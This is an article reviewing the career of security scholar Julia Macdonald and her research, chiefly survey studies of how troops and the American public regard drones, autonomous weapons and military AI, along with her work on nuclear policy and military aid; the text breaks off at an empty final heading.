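# Julia Macdonald: Career and Research on Drones, Autonomous Weapons and the Use of Force

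## Julia Macdonald's career and wider research

Julia Macdonald is a New Zealand scholar of security studies. She is Director of Research and Engagement at the Asia New Zealand Foundation, which works to build New Zealand's knowledge of Asia and ties with the region, and a research professor at the University of Denver's Korbel School of International Studies. In her best-known research, most of it with Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, she examines why soldiers, citizens, presidents and armed services accept some unmanned weapons and resist others. She and Schneider surveyed the service members who direct air strikes from the ground, studied American public opinion for a project in the US Defense Department's Minerva programme, and published *The Hand Behind Unmanned* in 2025.

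### Education and posts

Macdonald earned a BA in history and philosophy from the University of Otago in 2002 and an honours BA in international relations from the University of Canterbury in 2003, according to the University of Denver's profile, *Julia Mary Macdonald*. She then earned a master's degree from the University of Chicago in 2006 and a PhD in political science from George Washington University in 2016. As a doctoral candidate, she described her subject as signalling and threat credibility during crises.

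Her dissertation, *Credibility in Crises*, examines why a state believes some of an adversary's threats in a crisis and dismisses others. Macdonald argues that the answer lies in the beliefs of the threatened state's leader, who learns from earlier clashes, or "experiences of resolve", what the adversary wants and how much it is willing to sacrifice. How much the leader relies on those beliefs in the next crisis depends on whether the leader sees the main danger at home or abroad. A government with limited means has to choose which to focus on, and this choice affects how it uses its budget, troops and, above all, intelligence services. It therefore affects how much good information about the adversary reaches the leader in a crisis, and how far old beliefs go uncorrected. She tested the argument on the Suez Crisis of 1956, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Falklands War of 1982 and the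 Iraq wars of 1991–2003. These four cases, selected for the purpose, are enough to trace the process in detail but too few to show how common it is.

Macdonald held a Stanton Nuclear Security fellowship at MIT and a predoctoral fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. She then did a postdoctoral year in 2016–2017 at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs. According to Perry World House's page *Julia Macdonald*, she worked there on turning her dissertation into a book and on a series of papers about unmanned weapons. The University of Denver then hired her as an assistant professor. During those years she also won American University's Bridging the Gap Policy Engagement Fellowship and became a Public Impact Fellow at Denver.

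Her government career is harder to date. According to the Asia New Zealand Foundation's staff profile, *Dr Julia Macdonald*, she worked at the New Zealand Ministry of Defence before the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), but the profile gives no years for either. An author biography that the bookseller Agenda Bookshop prints with *Hand Behind Unmanned* also lists a position at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. The Foundation dates her Denver assistant professorship to 2017–2021, while Victoria University of Wellington's profile, *Julia Macdonald*, dates her DPMC work to 2020–2024, and neither institution explains the overlap.

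The University of Denver's directory still lists Macdonald as an assistant professor, a job she no longer holds, even on a page that places her under "DU Volunteer Faculty". Robert Coventry also used the old title in a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* that the CIA published in March 2026. The Hoover Institution had already called her a research professor when it launched the book in March 2025, and Victoria University of Wellington uses that title too. Victoria lists her among the staff of its Centre for Strategic Studies. According to a biography for another launch event, carried by Glean Report, she is a Senior Fellow there and regularly teaches courses at the university.

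### The National Security Strategy

At DPMC, Macdonald worked on New Zealand's first National Security Strategy, which was developed in response to the terrorist attack on mosques in Christchurch on 15 March 2019. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack called for stronger leadership on national security and more openness with the public about it. Cabinet commissioned the Strategy in July 2022, officials consulted the public until that October, and DPMC (2023) announced the launch on 4 August 2023.

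The New Zealand Government's *Secure Together Tō Tātou Korowai Manaaki* (2023) defines national security as protecting the country "from threats that would do us harm". The definition is narrower than it sounds because ministers wanted to keep threats separate from hazards, which already had their own risk management system, according to the Cabinet papers in DPMC's *Aotearoa New Zealand's first National Security Strategy* (2024). Some members of the public asked for a wider definition that included matters such as mental health. Officials declined because they did not want security agencies to take over problems that other parts of government handle better.

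The government attributes a worsening outlook to competition between states that puts international rules under pressure, problems that cross borders, and challenges to democracy at home. It criticises Russia's invasion of Ukraine and calls China "more assertive", while committing New Zealand to keep working with Beijing where interests converge. It says artificial intelligence offers opportunities but also amplifies threats from states and criminals. It lists twelve core issues, including disinformation, foreign interference, Pacific resilience, cyber security and space. For all of them, it promises to act earlier against threats, discuss them more openly and make its agencies work together. Cabinet attached no new money to the first programme of action, for 2023–2025, so agencies had to fund it from their existing budgets.

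Macdonald played a substantial part in the Strategy as a government official. When she spoke about it in September 2023, the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs, in *New Zealand's First National Security Strategy* (2023), listed her as Principal Policy Advisor in the Strategy Unit of DPMC's National Security Group. It credited her with leading work on developing and implementing the Strategy, and counted her in the team that wrote it. The positions are the government's, so no given sentence can be taken as Macdonald's own opinion. Cabinet had agreed the definition and the draft aims in 2022, officials consulted more than twenty agencies, and in June 2023 ministers sent a draft back and asked for something "shorter and sharper" and a better explanation of economic coercion.

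### The Asia New Zealand Foundation and nuclear weapons

At the Foundation she directs the research and engagement programme. The *July 2026 CE Update* by its chief executive, Suzannah Jessep (2026), describes some of the organisation's work in this field, including a delegation to the Asia Pacific Roundtable in Kuala Lumpur, a masterclass there for younger scholars, and the Perceptions of Asia research on how New Zealanders see the region. The Roundtable is a "Track II" dialogue, in which experts talk outside formal diplomacy.

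Macdonald also writes under her own name. In July 2026 she wrote about the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), two months after delegates from 191 countries had ended a review of the treaty without an agreed document for the third time running. In *The nuclear order is fraying. Abandoning it would be worse*, she accepts that the treaty is in trouble but argues for keeping it. She sees the trouble as centred in Asia, where China's arsenal has grown from around 500 warheads in 2023 to roughly 620 and North Korea has, by American estimates, enough material for 60 to 90.

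Macdonald sees several nuclear risks growing at once. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, lapsed in February 2026, and Washington and Beijing have no equivalent of the Cold War hotlines for clearing up misunderstandings. The norm against nuclear testing is weakening, which alarms Pacific islanders, who still live with the effects of more than 300 Cold War tests. Macdonald writes that only North Korea has tested since 1996, which overlooks the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. South Koreans are losing confidence in the American promise to defend them. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, 76.2 per cent favoured a South Korean bomb. Macdonald does not expect one soon, but thinks it would almost certainly make Japan and Taiwan reconsider their own positions on nuclear weapons.

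Her remaining worry is technology, which connects the article to her work on drones. In November 2024 Russia lowered its declared threshold for using nuclear weapons in response to conventional attacks on strategic infrastructure. Seven months later Ukrainian drones hit bases that house Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Moscow did not respond with nuclear weapons. Macdonald still sees a danger that will grow as cheap drones, autonomous systems and AI-enabled early warning spread, because they leave less time for decisions and less room for human judgement. Her example of such judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The Ukrainian case only partly supports her, because it shows that a cheap weapon can cross a nuclear power's declared threshold, but also that leaders in Moscow had the time and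 the will to hold back.

She defends the treaty because it created the inspections that give the world its best picture of who is building what, and because it helped prevent the 25 or 30 nuclear states that President Kennedy feared. The second claim is hard to test, since nobody can observe how many there would have been without the treaty. Her stronger evidence is that only four of eleven review conferences produced a consensus document and the treaty survived the other seven. She wants governments to repair the existing treaty because a replacement would be far harder to negotiate now. She also wants leaders of nuclear states to publicly recommit to the testing moratorium, military and unofficial channels to stay open, and inspectors to get more capacity and strong safeguards over arrangements such as the AUKUS submarine deal between Australia, Britain and the United States.

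She had been more open to new agreements at a Wellington conference that March, as the journalist Sam Sachdeva reported in *How NZ should handle nuclear weapons ‘turning point’*. She suggested that New Zealand encourage disarmament deals with "flexible, asymmetric limits" that take account of China's build-up. The two positions are compatible, because such limits would supplement the NPT. She also said that New Zealand's nuclear-free identity makes it hard for the country's politicians to discuss growing nuclear threats.

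### Research on aid, advice and innovation

Macdonald's main work on military aid also considers which enemy a leader fears most. After fifteen years of war in Afghanistan and Iraq, many in Washington hoped to train, advise and equip allied armies instead of sending large American forces. In *Small Footprint, Small Payoff*, Biddle, Macdonald and Baker (2017) asked how much this "security force assistance" improves the armies that receive it. They measured fighting skill rather than victory, since a skilled army can lose to a richer one.

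Their explanation comes from principal–agent theory, which economists use when one party pays another to do a job, the two want different things, and the payer cannot see everything the other does. The United States wants a competent army that will fight insurgents or invaders. The ruler it is helping often has more to fear from rivals inside the regime, including the ruler's own generals, and a competent army makes those generals more dangerous. So the ruler promotes cronies and uses the aid to keep factions in balance. Political scientists call such precautions "coup-proofing", and they connect the argument to civil–military relations, the question of how governments control their armed forces. Stable and legitimate governments rarely need this kind of aid, so the United States mostly ends up with troubled partners. The more a partner matters to Washington, the more safely it can also shirk,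 because it expects Americans to do the work instead.

Stephen Biddle and colleagues compared three cases of American military aid. In El Salvador in the 1980s, a small American mission brought modest gains. In Iraq after 2003, a huge effort left an army full of cronyism and corruption, and parts of it collapsed when militants took Mosul in 2014. South Korea's army improved far more after the North invaded in 1950. The invasion brought President Syngman Rhee's interests close to Washington's, and American advisers began to monitor Korean units closely and attach conditions to their help. The researchers concluded that aid can achieve only modest results, and only if the United States is intrusive and sets conditions, which it rarely does. Biddle told Kaitlin Lavinder of The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that no autocrat will sack a brother-in-law from command of a corps to get six American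 commandos.

Three cases leave room for other explanations. The notes to *Small footprint, small payoff* mention several for Korea, including the earlier American role in building its army, the country's ethnic homogeneity, and press censorship that let American officers threaten Rhee without a nationalist backlash. The paper also tests whether American aid tends to go to more corrupt states. The correlation was weak (−0.14, p = 0.09), so the argument rests mostly on the case studies.

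Two other articles examine who gets to advise leaders. In *Eisenhower's Scientists*, Macdonald used the American debate over a nuclear test ban from 1954 to 1958 to study why scientists sometimes shape policy and at other times have little effect on it. She found that scientists have most influence when the issue is complex and ambiguous, politicians depend on them, and they control the official channels of advice. Rival scientists outside those channels have to wait for an opening. When one comes, they attack the credibility of the established experts, gain access to political leaders and redirect the agenda.

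In *Innovation Inhibitors in War*, written when both were doctoral candidates, Macdonald and Adam Jungdahl examined why armies at war are slow to adopt better weapons. They blamed "gatekeepers", senior officers with rare expertise whose careers have fixed their ideas about how to fight and who filter out contrary advice. One of their two examples was James Ripley, the Union Army's ordnance chief in the American Civil War, who resisted breech-loading and repeating rifles although an ordinary marksman could fire seven rounds from a Spencer repeater in twelve seconds. The other was General Lesley McNair, who preferred anti-tank guns to a heavy tank in the Second World War. In exercises in 1941, those guns accounted for 91 per cent of the tanks "destroyed", but the rules favoured the guns, and McNair remained enthusiastic despite this flaw. Jungdahl and Macdonald chose only cases in which a gatekeeper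 blocked something useful. They presented the article as a way to build a theory and did not claim that the theory holds for armies in general.

### Unmanned, remotely piloted and autonomous

In her later work, Macdonald asks similar questions about unmanned systems, which are weapons or vehicles with no person aboard. This work depends on some distinctions that everyday talk of "drones" blurs. The publisher's description of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025) on the website of Schweitzer Online, a bookseller, counts mines, torpedoes, guided bombs, missiles and satellites as unmanned systems, along with drones. Other writers say "uncrewed" or, like the reviewer for Strategic Studies Quarterly, "uninhabited".

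A remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American Predator or Reaper, is one kind of unmanned system. A crew on the ground, often very far away, flies it and decides when to fire. An autonomous weapon system, once launched, selects and attacks targets without any further human decision. The difference depends on whether a human chooses the target, not on how far away the operator is. A cruise missile flying to coordinates that an officer chose is therefore unmanned but not autonomous in this sense. An aircraft that can fly itself but waits for a human to choose each target is not an autonomous weapon either.

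Much of the evidence about how people regard these weapons comes from survey experiments. In an ordinary survey, a researcher might find that people who like drones also favour air strikes, but cannot tell whether one attitude causes the other. In a survey experiment, the researcher writes versions of a scenario that differ in one respect, such as whether the aircraft has a pilot aboard, and randomly assigns one to each respondent. With enough respondents, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so the researcher can attribute a difference in their answers to the difference in wording. The method measures what people say about an imagined situation, which may differ from what they would do in a real one.

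## What soldiers who direct air strikes said about drones

In 2014, Macdonald and Schneider began studying whether the people who call in air strikes would accept unmanned aircraft in place of manned ones, and why.

### Close air support

Close air support is an air strike against an enemy near friendly troops. It can save a unit that is losing a firefight, but an error of a few dozen metres can kill the soldiers who asked for help. American forces therefore use a specialist, the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), to tell the pilot where the target and the friendly troops are, and to give or withhold clearance to attack. A joint fires observer (JFO) also observes the target and supplies targeting information, but has no authority to control the strike.

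In *JTACs keep pilots on target to minimize collateral damage*, Thacker quotes a senior sergeant in Afghanistan who said the controllers' main concern was preventing civilian deaths and friendly fire. An officer told the National Guard that a JTAC normally takes on some of the pilot's responsibility by working out which weapons the aircraft carries and how to use them. The choice of weapon depends on how far the target is from friendly troops.

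Macdonald and Schneider wanted these people's opinions because they know both ground combat and aircraft. They also thought JTACs were less biased than pilots, whose careers depend on one kind of aircraft or the other.

### The survey and its results

The fieldwork ran from 2014 to early 2015 and covered the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. Schneider and Macdonald (2016), in *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*, counted approximately 500 surveys and interviews. Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, put the number of JTACs and JFOs in the study at about 450. The two researchers visited bases from Camp Pendleton in California to Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and contacted veterans' groups, wing commanders and social media sites for JTACs. The result was a snowball sample, in which participants refer researchers to others they know.

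Respondents chose between a manned aircraft and an armed unmanned one in scenarios that varied the risk to the aircrew, troops on the ground, the mission and civilians. At the time, an armed unmanned aircraft meant a Predator, a Reaper or the Army's related Gray Eagle, all remotely piloted. The survey therefore compared aircraft with pilots on board to aircraft with remote pilots, and did not measure opinions of autonomous weapons.

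Schneider and Macdonald presented the results in "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones" (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2017). When both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk, 63 per cent of respondents preferred a manned aircraft, as quoted from the article by Askonas and Howard (2018) in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*. When the enemy was close and friendly fire was likely, almost 90 per cent did, according to a passage reproduced by Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*. The 63 per cent figure is in some ways more surprising, because protecting the aircrew is the most obvious reason to send a drone. Some of the other 37 per cent had no preference.

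The full study appeared in *Security Studies* in 2019 as *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*. According to Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, it found that soldiers' preferences varied with operational risk and that they favoured manned aircraft when combat troops were under fire. This is a narrower claim than the *Foreign Affairs* title, because it allows that soldiers may accept drones on other missions.

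More than a hundred answers also named a particular aircraft, though the researchers had not asked for one. Of these write-ins, 48 per cent named the A-10, a slow, low-flying jet built for close air support, 13 per cent the AC-130 gunship, nine per cent the F-16 and one per cent the F-15. The Air Force was then trying to retire the A-10, and Schneider and Macdonald used the write-ins to enter a public argument between Senator John McCain, who defended the aircraft, and General Mark Welsh, the head of the Air Force. Controllers praised the A-10's gun and its ability to stay overhead, but most of them talked about wanting a pilot who trained mainly to support ground troops. Schneider and Macdonald wondered whether the Air Force's move to multi-mission jets meant it was giving up on supporting ground troops. This is a question of service identity, an armed service's idea of what it is for and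 how it fights.

The write-ins also make the main result harder to interpret, because a respondent who pictured an A-10 as the manned aircraft and a Predator as the drone was comparing two machines that differed in much more than where the pilot sat. In interviews, the researchers removed that difference by asking JTACs to choose between ten remotely piloted A-10s and one manned A-10, and the JTACs chose the manned one. This is the best evidence in the study that the pilot's presence mattered in itself, though it depends on how people imagined an aircraft that did not exist. Askonas and Howard compared the question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he would like one horse or ten horseless carriages.

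### Confidence, trust and the "warm fuzzy"

Macdonald and Schneider explained the pattern by distinguishing confidence, the belief that an unmanned aircraft can do a mission effectively, from trust, the willingness to use one for that mission. A controller may believe that a Reaper will hit the target and still want a pilot overhead. Controllers wanted what Schneider and Macdonald called a "warm fuzzy", the reassurance of working with a pilot near enough to share the danger. Some interviewees dismissed drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional tie to the troops on the ground. Most interviewees knew that a human was flying the drone, and a few knew drone pilots personally, so simple ignorance of how drones work cannot explain the attitude.

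In *Foreign Affairs*, the two scholars concluded from this that building better drones would not solve the problem and urged policymakers to reconsider their commitment to an unmanned future.

Jon Askonas, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, and Colby Howard, who had served as a JTAC in Iraq, disputed the psychology. They described a "warm fuzzy" as a trained instinct for judging a pilot's competence over a radio link, and said controllers judge pilots by how well they do the job. If they are right, trust is mostly the same as confidence and will rise as drones perform better. They added that remote crews care intensely about close air support. For example, a drone operator identified only as Shantae told Air Forces Southern that the heart skips at the voice of a JTAC in a firefight. Askonas and Howard also counted one documented case of friendly fire on American troops from an unmanned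 aircraft in Iraq and Afghanistan, and dozens from manned ones, though they conceded that the comparison is inexact because manned aircraft were more numerous.

Macdonald and Schneider answered that they had studied why controllers held these perceptions and had taken no position on whether they were correct. They also defended emotional reactions as an important way for people to process information in combat. Given this answer, the friendly-fire record doesn't undermine the survey, since soldiers can distrust a weapon with a good record. It could still weaken the case for the policy advice, because if controllers were wrong about the danger, the sensible response might be to correct their beliefs and keep buying drones.

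Askonas and Howard also charged that the advice would have pilots risk their lives only to comfort troops on the ground. Macdonald and Schneider replied that they had not recommended this. They had not done so explicitly, but anyone who wants fewer unmanned aircraft on dangerous missions has to accept sending more aircrew.

### Familiarity and better engineering

Askonas and Howard attributed the results mainly to unfamiliarity, since people who had hardly used drones would naturally prefer the weapons they knew. They wrote that few JTACs and JFOs outside special operations could have worked with armed drones before about 2010, and that the Marines still had none of their own in 2018.

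Macdonald and Schneider found that neither service in Afghanistan or Iraq nor having controlled an armed drone in combat made a statistically significant difference to respondents' preferences. On average, drones accounted for 20 per cent of the aircraft missions that a respondent had controlled. Respondents above that average were slightly more favourable to drones, but the difference was not significant (p = .308).

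The researchers also tested whether knowing the crew affected which aircraft controllers preferred. Controllers had met a manned aircrew face to face before 12 per cent of missions and a drone crew before 6 per cent. They had spoken by phone with a manned aircrew before 30 per cent and with a drone crew before 13 per cent. Among controllers with more than average contact with drone crews, the share who preferred unmanned aircraft was twice as high, as was the share with no preference. That difference was not statistically significant either (p = .1146).

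A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect. In this survey it was about 31 per cent for experience and 11 per cent for contact. Researchers usually require less than 5 per cent before they call a result significant, so Macdonald and Schneider could not show that familiarity increases trust, but they also could not show that it has no effect. A real effect often fails such a test when few people are in the group that matters, and both differences were in the direction that Askonas and Howard would predict. A range of plausible effect sizes would have been more informative, because readers could have seen whether a large effect was still possible.

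The calculation behind these numbers also assumes a random sample, which this was not. Controllers were not randomly assigned to work with drones either, and those who often did may have served in special operations, which the researchers chose not to record for security reasons. Macdonald and Schneider interpreted their results cautiously and suggested that experience and contact with crews might increase trust. This position was closer to their critics' views than the one in the *Foreign Affairs* article.

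Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objected in CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) that better drones could solve many of the troops' concerns, and he wanted the United States to build them. He accepted that existing drones had serious limits. Their pilots see the battlefield through a "soda straw", a sharp but narrow video picture, while a pilot in a cockpit can look around and take in the wider scene much faster. Scharre acknowledged that there was no easy way to send a remote pilot enough data to match that.

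The disagreement is about whether soldiers would still distrust a drone that could do everything a manned aircraft can. Macdonald and Schneider admitted that they had not found the point at which confidence becomes high enough to create trust, perhaps because confidence in drones was still too low. That removes much of the support for their claim that better drones would not help. Only the study's A-10 question was meant to hold the aircraft constant, and the JTACs who answered it may have imagined the remote versions as having a Predator's narrow view.

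### The objections from drone crews

In April 2018 Anderson and eight other service members, including senior Predator and Reaper pilots, published the most detailed criticism. They objected first to the sample. JFOs cannot control a strike from any aircraft, so the critics compared asking them which one they would use to asking unlicensed cyclists about motorcycle helmets. A JFO near the target still has a stake in who is flying overhead, and the answer is useful evidence of how troops feel. But it is no substitute for a JTAC's professional judgement, so combining the two groups matters if they answered differently. The critics also noted that roughly half of the Marines' controllers are themselves aircrew from manned aircraft, which weakens the claim that JTACs have no stake in the choice.

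Snowball sampling tends to gather friends and colleagues who think alike, so the figures of 63 and 90 per cent may not hold for all American controllers. The finding that preferences shifted with the risk is less affected, because it depends on comparing scenarios within the sample.

Anderson and colleagues also objected to the survey's age, comparing it to a poll of Americans about aircraft carriers taken in 1940 and published in 1944 as a warning against carriers. Macdonald and Schneider had already called their data a "snapshot" of 2014 and early 2015, and agreed that the survey's timing might explain the disagreement. The critics also offered reasons why opinion might have been poor at the time. Since 2001, Air Force Predators had received less than 4 per cent of the training time per flight hour that fighters received, and controllers who doubted Predator crews may have noticed their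 lack of training.

The critics' objection to generalising is harder to answer. All the armed drones in the survey came from one family of designs, and the critics compared generalising from them to describing fruit after seeing only grapes. A Reaper's crew talks to a JTAC by radio much as a fighter pilot does, so a JTAC who distrusts that crew is distrusting other people. We can infer little from this about how a JTAC would regard a machine that chose its own targets. The problem has since grown. The Hoover Institution, introducing Schneider and Macdonald's 2025 book, calls the picture of drone war built on the Predator and Reaper out of date, now that cheap quadcopters, mines and missiles dominate in Ukraine, Israel and Iran.

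### What strike counts can show

Anderson and colleagues relied most on what controllers did in the war against the Islamic State (ISIL). If controllers disliked drones, they argued, the drones' share of strikes should have levelled off or fallen as more manned fighters arrived. Instead, strikes by both kinds of aircraft grew. Predators and Reapers made about 7 per cent of Air Force strikes in the region in 2015 and 9 per cent in 2016. They had some part in 50,301 of 61,723 strikes, often by finding the target or guiding another aircraft's weapon.

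These numbers are an imperfect measure of controllers' preferences. Strikes by every kind of aircraft increase when the fighting does, and controllers can only choose among the aircraft available. A drone that stays overhead for hours will often be there when a manned jet is not. The critics themselves say that the bombs on most fighters were too large for targets beside friendly troops in a city, while the Reaper's small Hellfire missile was not. A controller could therefore choose the Reaper for its missile and still wish that its pilot were closer.

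Low strike counts don't prove distrust either, because Reaper drones spend much of their time watching, and commanders usually send jets up to bomb. Drones flew a third of the Air Force's missions in the region but made only those few per cent of strikes. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) reports a similar gap for Britain, whose Reapers made 398 strikes on 2,423 missions over Iraq and Syria, while its manned jets struck on 1,238 of 2,979.

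Many of the controllers were also far from the fighting. The American general in charge of the air campaign said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Way to Use JTACs* that his JTACs approved strikes from operations centres and none were with Iraqi ground forces. Brady (2020), an Air Force major, describes a strike in the same war in which a distant controller used close air support procedures although the nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres away. Macdonald and Schneider found the strongest preference for manned aircraft when troops on the ground were in danger, and strikes like these provide no evidence about that situation.

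The critics' best cases involve strikes with friendly troops close by. In Sirte, Libya, over 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", sometimes within 25 metres of friendly forces. In Manbij, Syria, drones fired more than 300 Hellfires and made about 40 per cent of the coalition's strikes. Macdonald and Schneider define trust as willingness to use, and controllers in both battles were plainly willing to use drones when a mistake could kill people on their own side. Their survey, however, asked which aircraft respondents would rather have. Someone can prefer a manned jet and still readily accept a Reaper, so the Sirte strikes are compatible with the survey answers, but they are harder to reconcile with the headline "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones".

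### Later surveys about artificial intelligence

Researchers have since moved from drones to artificial intelligence, and have mostly questioned officers and cadets in classrooms. Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and published the results in January 2026. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of a scenario at once to estimate the effect of each. Officers read about the Army using a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The features included the technology's purpose and precision, how much control humans kept, the casualties, and who regulated the technology.

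On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when it was not fully autonomous. International regulation and fewer civilian and friendly casualties also increased trust. Lushenko had expected more trust in ground-based systems, partly because of Macdonald and Schneider's finding about troops under fire, but the type of platform was not among the factors that mattered. The small sample consisted of nearly a hundred officers, chosen for convenience and not representative of the American military, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*.

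Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured behaviour as well as opinion in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told the adviser was still in testing. The rates were almost the same for AI and human advisers (6.5 and 6.1 per cent).

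This is close to what Askonas and Howard said of JTACs, that professionals judge a system by its record. It is weaker evidence about the "warm fuzzy", since no one's life depends on how a cadet sorts pictures. Kahn and colleagues also compared the cadets with 702 young members of the public from nine countries, all of whom had attended university. The public changed their answers more often and paid little attention to how well tested the adviser was. The researchers concluded that cadets judge better when to trust AI, and suggested that military education may be responsible. But they had surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also had less reason to take advice, because they were better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public.

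## What the American public said about drones and autonomous systems

Schneider and Macdonald also asked Americans when they would choose a drone over a manned aircraft. Polls had already found that most Americans approved of drone strikes, with 65 per cent approving in a Gallup poll of February 2013 and 58 per cent in a Pew poll of May 2015. But the pollsters had asked only about drones, so people who approved might have approved of the same strike by any aircraft.

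### The survey of November 2015

On 5 and 6 November 2015, the two researchers surveyed a representative online sample of 2,148 adults, and they reported the results in CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016). Respondents read about a planned American air strike and chose an unmanned aircraft, a manned one, either, or no strike. Five scenarios varied the danger to aircrew, ground troops or civilians, the value of the objective, and the chance of retaliation. Two more varied the strike's legal support. Each scenario had two versions, and each respondent saw one at random.

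Danger to the aircrew mattered most, and no other risk had even half as large an effect. The share of respondents who chose the unmanned aircraft was 58 per cent when the enemy had advanced missiles and fighters, but 23 per cent when it had no air defences, in which case respondents had no clear preference between the two types of aircraft. The share who wanted no strike hardly changed, so the danger altered which aircraft people wanted much more than whether they wanted to attack. This does not prove casualty aversion, the public's supposed unwillingness to accept military deaths, because respondents can spare a pilot without giving anything up when a drone is available.

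Neither danger to ground troops nor the chance of retaliation made a significant difference. Respondents clearly preferred drones in both versions of both scenarios, including the situation where the air controllers had most wanted a pilot overhead.

The exception was danger to civilians. When there were credible reports of civilians near the target, 25 per cent chose a manned aircraft and 16 per cent an unmanned one. Twice as many rejected the strike altogether as when no civilians were nearby. Schneider and Macdonald suggested that respondents may have thought drones either less accurate or more likely to take a risky shot. The second explanation fits the answers to the survey's knowledge questions better, since 60 per cent of respondents believed that drones were both more precise than manned aircraft and more likely to launch strikes.

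The researchers counted that belief among many errors. Over half of the respondents did not identify the Predator as an armed drone, two thirds did not identify the Reaper as one, and 21 per cent thought the F-16 fighter was unmanned. Sixty-seven per cent wrongly thought drones were better than manned aircraft at surviving strong defences, and 64 per cent wrongly thought drones could fly in the same weather. Half believed drones had different rules of engagement. Schneider and Macdonald argued that such errors could explain some of the preference for drones, but they did not test this by correcting the errors for some respondents and comparing the answers. Someone who knows what a drone can do may still choose one to avoid risking a pilot's life.

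The type of aircraft made little difference to how respondents judged legality. When lawmakers agreed that a strike was legal, more respondents accepted it from either kind of aircraft, and when lawmakers disagreed, more rejected it. International law had almost the same effect. The researchers concluded that Americans do not hold drones to a looser legal standard. But these are averages, and responses differed by party. When lawmakers disagreed, support for an unmanned strike rose by seven points among Republicans and fell by ten among Democrats.

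Veterans favoured manned aircraft more than any other group did, although on average they too chose drones more often. They preferred a manned aircraft when the objective was valuable and when ground troops or civilians were in great danger. CNAS reports that 32 per cent of veterans and 14 per cent of non-veterans chose a manned aircraft in the civilian scenario. For the overall result to be 25 per cent, as reported, about three fifths of the sample would have to be veterans, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction matches what the controllers said.

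### Whether drones make the public readier to use force

Critics of drones feared that removing the risk to pilots would make Americans more willing to fight abroad. Schneider and Macdonald thought their results cast doubt on this. They also asked about ten real targets, including the Islamic State and Iran's nuclear facilities. Drones led manned aircraft by an average of 15 points, but most respondents chose "either" or "neither". When the objective had little value, people tended to reject the strike whichever aircraft was used. The researchers estimated that the preference for drones might raise approval of air strikes by only 10 to 15 per cent.

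An increase of that size could still turn a minority into a majority. The larger problem is that every respondent could choose a drone, so the survey never compared approval of a drone strike with approval of the same strike by manned aircraft. It therefore doesn't show whether the 58 per cent who chose a drone against strong air defences would have supported the strike without one. If many of them would have rejected it, drones raised support for force a great deal. The survey is good evidence that many Americans judge a strike mainly by its target, but it cannot rule out what the critics feared.

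Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made the missing comparison in another CNAS study, giving half of the respondents in each scenario a drone and the other half a crewed aircraft (Horowitz 2017). AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports that almost 70 per cent were willing to deploy drones in contested territory, and that the type of aircraft significantly affected decisions to start or escalate a conflict. CNAS recruited members of the public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so the 70 per cent may not hold for the whole country, though this matters less for the comparison between aircraft. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, a book of survey experiments on Americans, describes the effects of drones as "important but nuanced". The more direct evidence therefore goes against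 the 2016 conclusion, at least in its strong form.

### The Minerva project on autonomy

Macdonald and Schneider next studied machines that make their own decisions. The Minerva Research Initiative, a Defense Department program that funds unclassified social science, gave $1 million for a three-year project called "The Disruptive Effects of Autonomy". The grant went to the University of Pennsylvania, with teams at Denver, Yale and the Naval War College, where Schneider then worked. Macdonald led Denver's part and explained it to Chapman in *Professor’s Research Explores How Humans Respond When Autonomous Systems Report for Duty*. The article is undated but must come from her time as an assistant professor, between 2017 and 2021.

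Macdonald called the wide use of autonomous systems an "impending reality" and pointed to self-driving cars and Siri. She wanted to know whether soldiers would risk their lives with a machine watching over them instead of a person, and whether public support for using force would change when such machines did the fighting. She said Minerva's officials did not tell researchers what the officials wanted to hear, and sometimes did not know themselves.

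Macdonald thought that people who accepted drones would not necessarily accept autonomous systems. She pointed out that a drone's crew can abort a mission at any moment, whereas an autonomous system can pick a new target by itself. "Once you let it loose, it's loose," she told Chapman. She is right about who chooses the target, but she overstates the loss of control. A designer could let a weapon choose its targets and still allow an operator to recall it, and people might accept that weapon more readily than one that could not be recalled.

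She also planned survey experiments that would vary whether the military, the federal government or a contractor decided to use the system. She thought the public might well judge the same outcome differently depending on who had made the decision. In two later papers, she, Schneider, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn took a simpler approach and asked people directly what they thought of autonomous technologies.

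### Support in 2018 and 2020

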